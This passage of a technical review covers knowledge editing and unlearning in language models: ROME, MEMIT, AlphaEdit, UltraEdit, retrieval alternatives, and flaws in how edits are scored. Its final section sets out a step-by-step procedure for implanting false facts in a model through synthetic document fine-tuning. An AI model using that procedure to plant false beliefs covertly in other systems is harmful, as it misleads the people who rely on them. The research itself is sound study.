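The researchers scored how well each method's changes distinguished the weights holding the target information from all others, with 0.5 again meaning chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored much above chance. SimNPO scored highest of these, at 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights.

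Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the deleted addresses again. The method with the correct weights was also the most resistant to this test, while many addresses resurfaced after unlearning with AlphaEdit and with MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose where to act. But SimNPO, despite its poor localization, was as resistant as the method with the correct weights for phone and driver's licence numbers.

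This is the best evidence so far that knowing the location could help, but the methods differed in their training objectives as well as in the weights they changed. A fairer control would apply the same objective to an equally large random set of weights. Other researchers ran such a control after confining facts about fictitious authors to 10% of the value vectors in a model's MLP layers. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the vectors that held the facts didn't balance forgetting and retention significantly better than changing random ones. The researchers didn't test whether the facts resurfaced after further training.

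Combining the two designs would answer the question for planted facts. Researchers would apply the same objective to the correct weights in one model and to a random set of the same size in another, then test both models with rephrased questions and retraining. If the deleted facts came back less often in the first model, that would show that location matters for lasting removal.

Ordinary facts need a different test, because nobody knows their true location. Researchers could take pairs of facts that a method locates in different places, and edit each fact once at its own location and once at the other's. If edits at a fact's own location consistently lasted better, the method's result would be useful for that fact. If the swap made no difference, one well-chosen location per model would be enough.

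## How many facts can be edited before the model breaks?

Keeping a model's knowledge up to date could take thousands of edits, but ROME works for only a few. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to insert false statements from CounterFact into a single copy of GPT-J, one after another. The edits worked well up to 10 facts, but the results were worse by 32. After 10,000 edits, efficacy and specificity were both 50.2%. Both measures compare two answers, so a model that can no longer distinguish them would be expected to score about 50%.

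### Storing thousands of facts in one step

The same paper introduced MEMIT, which computes a weight change for a whole batch of facts. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values that an MLP layer already stores, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. ROME requires its one new pair to hold exactly. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that gives the smallest total error on old and new pairs together:

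$$\|(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

At the minimum,

$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = V_0K_0^{\top} + V_1K_1^{\top}$$

ROME's assumption about the old pairs, $WK_0K_0^{\top} = V_0K_0^{\top}$, applies here too, and subtracting it leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$$

Here $R$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, and $C_0$ protects the existing keys. As in ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate the covariance of the old keys from ordinary text, but they then multiply it by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones.

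The two-dimensional memory from the ROME example, where the edit was to map (1, 0) to (0, 1), shows the difference:

| Key | Old value | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.8, 1.2) |

For a single fact, MEMIT changes the weights in the same direction as ROME, but here the change is 40% as large. If the old keys counted a tenth as much, it would be 87% as large.

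MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change. Because this edit alters the activations in later layers, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining change. It continues this way through layer 8, which supplies the rest.

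The table gives the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits:

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

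With 10,000 facts to insert, MEND had almost no effect, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT's result was a large advance in 2022, since earlier methods had managed a few dozen facts at most. But MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts in one batch, and new facts usually arrive over time.

### When one batch follows another

In sequential editing, each batch changes a model that earlier batches have already changed. MEMIT's $C_0$ describes only the keys from before any editing, so nothing protects the facts edited in earlier batches, and the small errors on old facts can add up.

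*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Specificity fell steadily, as it had with ROME, but the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as it had with ROME. Newer models can be more fragile. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested MEMIT with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Efficacy was still 98.6% on GPT-J but only 65.7% on Llama 3 8B, whose scores on six general language tasks were also falling towards zero.

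### Editing only where no stored key points

Fang and colleagues proposed AlphaEdit as a remedy. If a change satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so every stored key keeps its value. They call the set of such changes the null space of $K_0$.

Suppose the two-dimensional memory stores only the keys (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the edit is again to map (1, 0) to (0, 1). One solution is to subtract a key's second entry from its first, multiply (−1, 1) by the result, and add that to the key's value. For (1, 0) the difference is 1, so the value becomes (0, 1). For (1, 1) and (2, 2) the difference is 0, so their values don't change.

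For a real layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the keys $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, and compute $K_0K_0^{\top}$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the stored keys extend along it.
3. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are practically zero (below 0.01), as the columns of a matrix $U$, and form the projection $P = UU^{\top}$.
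4. Allow only changes of the form $\Delta P$, and find the one that minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The first term fits the new facts and the second keeps the change small. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. The solution resembles MEMIT's formula, with the projection in place of $C_0$:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

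The projection doesn't depend on the new facts, so one computation of $P$ serves for every batch.

In June 2026 Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the main experiment with the original code. (Their summary of MEMIT leaves out $C_0$, and so wrongly describes the method as having no explicit protection for old facts.) The table gives results after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

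| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |

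The original scores hold up, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 89% to 68% for Llama 3 8B, even though the method is supposed to leave preserved facts untouched. That guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample. CounterFact tests subjects similar to the edited one, and their keys may be close to the edited key but missing from the sample. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests specificity on randomly chosen facts, the score barely changed (31.9% before, 32.6% after). The side effects therefore seem to fall mainly on facts about similar subjects.

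### Other models and longer sequences

Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit on five newer models. Efficacy on CounterFact was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, whose specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Efficacy was above 91% for two small Llama 3.2 models, but only 45.3% for Gemma-2-2B. They suspect this is because Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged. Phi-3 reached 48.9%, but it had scored 46.4% before any editing, so the test barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in this model and is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

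Llama 3 8B's general abilities held steady up to 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but got much worse beyond about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

Efficacy followed a stranger course:

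| Model | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

All four models performed at chance level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J had almost completely recovered by 10,000, but Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the recovery is real.

The edited models also often wrote incoherent text. A fault in the code that generates text caused part of the problem. Replacing this code fixed the output of the unedited models, but the edited models stayed incoherent. If editing is the cause, the standard measures miss serious damage, because a model can rank one answer above another and still be unable to write a sensible sentence.

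### Why the null space leaks

AlphaEdit's guarantee requires directions orthogonal to every stored key. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that in practice there are usually none, because $K_0K_0^{\top}$ rarely has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, so every edit slightly affects the stored facts.

If the stored keys in the two-dimensional example are (1.04, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.04) instead of lying exactly on the diagonal, the eigenvalue for the direction (1, −1) becomes 0.0064. This is below the threshold, so the same edit is still allowed, but it shifts the value of (1.04, 0.96) by (−0.08, 0.08). One such shift may be harmless, but ten in the same direction add up to (−0.8, 0.8).

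Liu and colleagues measured the leakage as the total change in the outputs for the keys in $K_0$. In Llama 3 8B, the leakage grew throughout 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT. Their method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection but puts the penalty for disturbing old facts back into the objective. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits.

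Protecting earlier edits also preserves the model's general abilities. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If two edits have overlapping keys and the method ignores the first when making the second, their weight changes reinforce each other along the overlap. Taking the earlier keys into account removes much of the overlap, so the total change to the weights stays smaller. The proof assumes that edits don't work against each other. In an experiment with MEMIT, replacing the earlier keys with random ones also reduced the total change but made the edits less successful.

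The next table gives efficacy on CounterFact after edits made one fact at a time. The test is stricter here, since the new answer has to be the model's top choice, and all three methods protect earlier edits:

| Model and method | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 74.5 | 27.2 |
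| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 96.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit's failure on Llama 3 matches the reproduction, but its 95.9% on GPT-J does not, so the sudden drop that Suresh and Hariharan saw in GPT-J at 5,000 edits may come from their set-up. MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit on Llama 3 at 5,000 edits, so the projection does not always help when both methods protect earlier edits.

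With either of its two additions removed, BetaEdit had zero efficacy on Llama 3 after 5,000 edits. Even with both, its specificity on CounterFact fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over 10,000 edits. The method also depends on each edit having its own subject. When Liu and colleagues made the edits at the last token of the prompt, which many prompts share, efficacy on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. They expect similar problems when several edits concern the same subject.

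### Two million edits

*UltraEdit* describes a method that uses neither a sample of stored keys nor a search for each new value. For each fact, one forward and one backward pass give two vectors: the input $h$ to the weight matrix, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The method joins them into one vector $z$ and normalises each entry:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

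Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After a batch of $n$ facts with mean $\bar{z}$, following $N$ earlier ones, the mean becomes

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{n}{N + n}(\bar{z} - \mu)$$

Splitting $\hat{z}$ again gives the normalised vectors $\tilde{h}$ and $\tilde{g}$. The layer's output should move against the gradient, so the desired change is $v = -\eta\,\|\tilde{h}\|^2\,\tilde{g}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the rows of $H$ and $V$ are the inputs and desired changes for the batch, the weight change is

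$$\Delta = (H^{\top}H + I)^{-1}H^{\top}V$$

This formula has no $C_0$. *UltraEdit* argues that normalisation takes its place by making the covariance of the old keys close to the identity matrix. The argument is loose, because scaling each entry separately does not remove the correlations between entries, and $H$ contains the inputs before normalisation.

The experiments are much larger than any before them. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and a language model wrote the questions. After two million edits in batches of 100, efficacy was between 80.7% and 83.5% on four models with six to eight billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, it was 83.5%, only slightly below the 85.7% measured after 20,000 edits.

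However, the tests of general ability stopped at 20,000 edits. Up to that point, Llama 3 8B stayed close to its original scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU. The reported specificity doesn't show whether the model kept its general ability after more edits. It was 78.1% on Llama 3 after two million edits, but a later study by other researchers gives 27.2% for the unedited model on the same benchmark. A score that nearly triples is not measuring whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Editing may have taught the model the style of answer that the benchmark expects.

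### Why running normalisation helps

In that later study, *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same normalisation in several editors that keep working over long sequences of edits. They also noticed that early edits made later ones more successful. When they skipped the first half of a sequence, the edits in the second half worked less well.

They explain this as a feedback loop. Gradients from different facts share a component that would push every update in the same direction. Subtracting the running mean removes this component, and does so more completely as the mean includes more edits. What remains is specific to each fact, so updates for unrelated facts are nearly orthogonal and interfere little. Because the updates also stay limited in size, the model changes slowly, which keeps the running mean and standard deviation accurate for the next batch.

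The theorems behind this account assume that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less as editing goes on. Ma and colleagues can't observe the true distribution, but their running estimates of it did drift less over time. The account also fits measurements in GPT-J, where the angle between consecutive updates stayed close to 90 degrees with normalisation and moved far from it without.

Normalisation may also have a simpler role, which is to make the updates large enough. Removing it from UltraEdit cut average efficacy on ZsRE from 84.5% to 36.2%, which is also the average of the figures that Ma and colleagues give for the three models before any editing. In their own ablation, efficacy was 39.1% both for the unedited model and for the editor without normalisation. This suggests that the edits had no effect, rather than that they broke the models. Freezing the mean and standard deviation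 while editing continued did break the model, leaving an efficacy of 1.1%, so keeping these statistics current does matter for stability.

Their own editor, StableEdit, starts with warm-up edits and removes correlations between the entries of the gradient. After 500,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, its efficacy was 72.4%, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit. They found general abilities largely intact in tests of up to 30,000 edits, but the effect of millions of edits is still unknown.

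### Small changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that editing weights is risky whatever the algorithm. They record a layer's activations for $n$ inputs and find the principal directions, the axes along which the activations vary. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, the activations typically have size $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ along it. If an edit moves an activation by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

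$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an edit moves an activation by 0.01 along each of two directions, and the activation's normal size is 5 along the first and 0.001 along the second. The edit is 0.2% of the normal size along the first direction and ten times the normal size along the second. Real layers are even more uneven. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest. If many edits move activations in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

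The argument assumes that activations vary very unevenly across directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay fixed. Ren and colleagues found that the weakest directions shift quickly during sequential editing, and they call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. They also don't claim that weak directions carry anything important, so a large $R_k$ need not harm the model's answers.

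As edits accumulated, larger distortions, measured by $R_k$, went with lower efficacy for ROME and MEMIT, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, and none of its four correlations with performance was statistically significant. Even the strong correlations don't establish that distortion causes damage, because both could increase with the number of edits. AlphaEdit's projection doesn't directly address the risk of distortion, since it limits which keys trigger a change and not the direction in which the output moves.

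### Looking facts up instead

The same study compared weight editors with a retrieval method called SCR. It stores new facts as text, finds those relevant to a question, and puts them in the prompt. The models had to write out their answers, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right. The table gives results for sequential editing with ZsRE facts on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Locality corresponds to specificity, and portability means using a fact in further reasoning:

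| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR averaged 60.2% over the four measures, while AlphaEdit, the best weight editor in the comparison, averaged 24.2%. The weight editors often failed even on a single edit, which succeeded in only 36% of cases with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. GRACE uses an external memory but generalized poorly, so an external memory isn't enough by itself. AlphaEdit preserved the model's mathematical reasoning through 100 edits, while ROME reduced it to almost nothing.

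Three of the researchers had earlier proposed SCR, and UltraEdit was not among the editors they tested. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone who wants a model to give up-to-date answers has good reason to try retrieval first. Retrieval does make every question take longer to answer, because the system has to search its memory and the model has to read a longer prompt, while an edited model runs as fast as the original.

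Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, leave the model's existing weights unchanged and add one neuron, whose weights a second network generates for each question. A classifier first checks whether the question concerns an edited fact, and if it doesn't, the method sets the neuron's weights to zero. In tests with 1,024 to 10,000 edits, the method scored better overall than MEMIT and the other editors tested, and its lead grew with the number of edits. Generating the neuron's weights takes 50 steps, which adds computation to each question about an edited fact.

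## Does an edited model treat the new fact as true?

An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change the model's answers to related questions. The model should say that the tower is in Italy, that the landmarks near it are Roman, and that the Tiber flows through its city. Directions to the tower from the Colosseum should stay within Rome. The tower should also appear when the model lists Rome's sights, a reversed question that most editing methods fail. The tower's height and builder should stay the same. Tests of efficacy and paraphrases cover almost none of these related facts.

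### What should follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling. The benchmark then asks six kinds of question:

- Logical generalization: is Prince also the new person's sibling?
- Composition with a later fact: what are the professions of Prince's siblings?
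- Composition with an earlier fact: who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince?
- Aliases: who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson?
- Preservation: is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling?
- Relation specificity: is Prince's mother still the same?

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across models. Accuracy was at least 86.8% on questions with aliases, but ROME on GPT-2 XL scored only 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of composition. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts.

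Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of the question outperformed ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and no answer in the rest. So the edit often disturbed related facts without updating them.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested questions that need two to four facts in a row. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They chose chains in which GPT-J knew every single fact, and counted an answer as correct if the model got any of three phrasings right:

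| GPT-J | All single facts recalled (%) | Multi-step questions (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions about them. Accuracy improved when the model wrote out its steps, but remained far below its level before the edit.

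How these editors work may explain this. If the edited fact is the second step, its subject doesn't appear in the question, so the model may never produce the stored key, as with reversed questions. If it is the first step, the stored value only has to make the model say "Rishi Sunak", and may lack the information later layers use to look up Sunak's wife. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that editing several layers helps, and this may be why.

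Zhong and colleagues' remedy, MeLLo, stores the edits as text instead of changing the model's weights. It has the model split a question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against the stored edits. MeLLo did much better than the methods that edit the weights.

Later work has found the same weakness. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as reasoning steps increase. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find and edit connected facts as well, but still describes logical generalization as the hardest category. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Chen, Luo and colleagues edited three models to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions. AlphaEdit's efficacy ranged from 32.6% to 60.0%, and its accuracy on new clinical scenarios that needed the same knowledge ranged from 27.8% to 56.7%. Editing in the model's own explanation instead of the bare answer improved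 results by up to 11.3%.

An edit can also leave related facts in place that reveal the old one. If an edit moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to another school, Ilvermorny, but leaves him in Gryffindor, anyone can work out the original school by asking which school Gryffindor belongs to. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tested this with chains of up to five questions. In its case study of AlphaEdit, over 80% of the samples still revealed the original fact indirectly.

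### How scoring can flatter an editor

Many studies measure efficacy with teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator gives the model the question together with the correct answer and reads its prediction for every answer token in a single pass.

Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that would have begun with "Marie" gets the first token wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The model scores two out of three, even though it would not have written that answer on its own.

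Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They edited Llama-2 7B Chat to correct questions it had answered wrongly, one edit at a time, and then let it answer as it would in ordinary use. Six editors averaged 38.5%, whereas the usual tests give about 96%. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, they changed the conditions separately. The table arranges their results so that each row adds one realistic condition to the row above:

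| Condition | Fine-tuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| The model writes its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

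Scores drop most for WISE and GRACE, which both keep edits in added memory. Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, but letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by almost 23. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so any text after that isn't scored. In one case, the model correctly answered "Mary Kom" and then described her as the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

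Part of the final drop therefore reflects models that produce the new answer but then keep generating text. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, argue that judging up to 512 tokens of text biases the result when the answer has fewer than five tokens. That is a fair objection to using the figure to measure stored knowledge, but a user would still see the extra errors.

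Gu and colleagues also found that teacher forcing greatly raised scores. On ZsRE facts, unedited Llama 3 8B scored 45.7% with it and 18.1% without it. After 1,000 edits, the corresponding scores were 96.2% and 78.0% for AlphaEdit, and 89.9% and 58.5% for UltraEdit.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Free writing is a stricter test, but a model can still do well on it by producing the right word. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether the rest of the sentence affects what an edited model says. They edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English instead of French, then gave them the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing models to say that it is *not* English and then asking what it is. "English" is the wrong continuation in both cases.

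They tested nine editors on two models, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the edited word after AlphaEdit:

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt (%) | Plain edit, negated prompt (%) | Negated edit, plain prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

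Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four datasets, but their WikiCounterfact figures for negated prompts don't support that. On the other three datasets, the word "not" had much less effect than it should have.

Some researchers compare editing to an adversarial attack, which makes a small change to an input to force a chosen output. An editing method likewise searches for a small change that forces a chosen word, and nothing in its objective requires the model to use the meaning of the sentence. The mathematics of ROME and its successors supports this comparison. The key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so any difference in the model's output has to come from later layers.

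Language models can also handle negation badly without editing, so a fair baseline would be how often the unedited model completes the negated prompt with "French".

The second test avoids that problem. Liu and colleagues gave the model the edited statement and asked whether it was true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 86.0%, but the model answered "true" for only 31.2% of the edited statements. For MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so both edited models answered "true" less often than chance for statements they had just been edited to complete.

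### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases in which an edited model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from a list. Their multiple-choice test offers the model's original answer and the edited one, sometimes with a third option, "uncertain". They also supplied passages that supported one side or the other. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama 3 8B chose the new answer, after 1,000 edits:

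| Editor | No passage (%) | Passage for the old answer (%) | Passage for the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

AlphaEdit changed most of the choices, while UltraEdit and the learned editor RLEdit barely changed them. Gu and Huang also developed UltraEdit, so the result counts against their own method.

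A passage supporting the old answer undid nearly all of AlphaEdit's effect. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile memory, but the unedited model also followed the passages closely. Users often want a model to follow a document, so the results with a passage are weaker evidence about the edit than the model's choices without one.

Correcting an edit was also difficult. Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with conflicting ones and then edited the first set back in. AlphaEdit's share of correct choices fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the third, although both rounds had the same target answers.

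### Telling good evidence from bad

Edits may also affect how a model handles facts that nobody edited. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, September 2026) tests this with 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knew well before editing. None of them shared a subject with the 1,000 edits. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages: one that agrees with the model's remembered answer, one that reports a genuine update, one that makes a plain false claim, and one that makes the false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The model's preference is

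$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ the remembered answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ the alternative. The sign of $M$ shows which answer wins, and its size shows how decisively.

A system can use that size to decide when to abstain if its more confident decisions are more often right. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the error is its least confident decision, the error rates for the one, two, three and four most confident decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If the error is its most confident decision, the rates are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. Anand measured this average as the area under a curve, so a rise means confidence has become a worse guide to whether a decision is right.

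| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU (%) | Spread of preferences, compared with before | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random change of similar size | 62.50 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The gentle version didn't change the MMLU score, but it made the model much worse at telling when to trust a passage. The spread column shows that the model's preferences on plain false claims had bunched together. General damage doesn't seem to explain this, since random changes severe enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% raised the area by 0.088, less than MEMIT did. But the LoRA model did suffer some damage. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0.

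Anand then let the models answer freely with three retrieved documents, one correct, one out of date and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle LoRA. This was a stress test, because every question came with conflicting documents. Accuracy also fell in Mistral-7B, but the size of the drop varied more than threefold with the order of the edits.

MMLU accuracy fell to chance (25%) for three of the five main combinations of model and editor: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral, and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal, so a model can be ruined without the standard scores showing it. Anand used the published settings, except for estimating the covariance of the keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. That may have hurt AlphaEdit and MEMIT, so the failures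 don't prove that the published versions break at this point.

### Training on documents that assert the fact

A model originally learns a fact from many documents that mention it, use it and draw conclusions from it. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with AlphaEdit and with prompting, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure is as follows:

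1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model invent kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise 40,000 of them.
3. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a tag in front of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the model brings up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.
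4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA, using ordinary next-token prediction.

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes trained to separate true statements from false ones.

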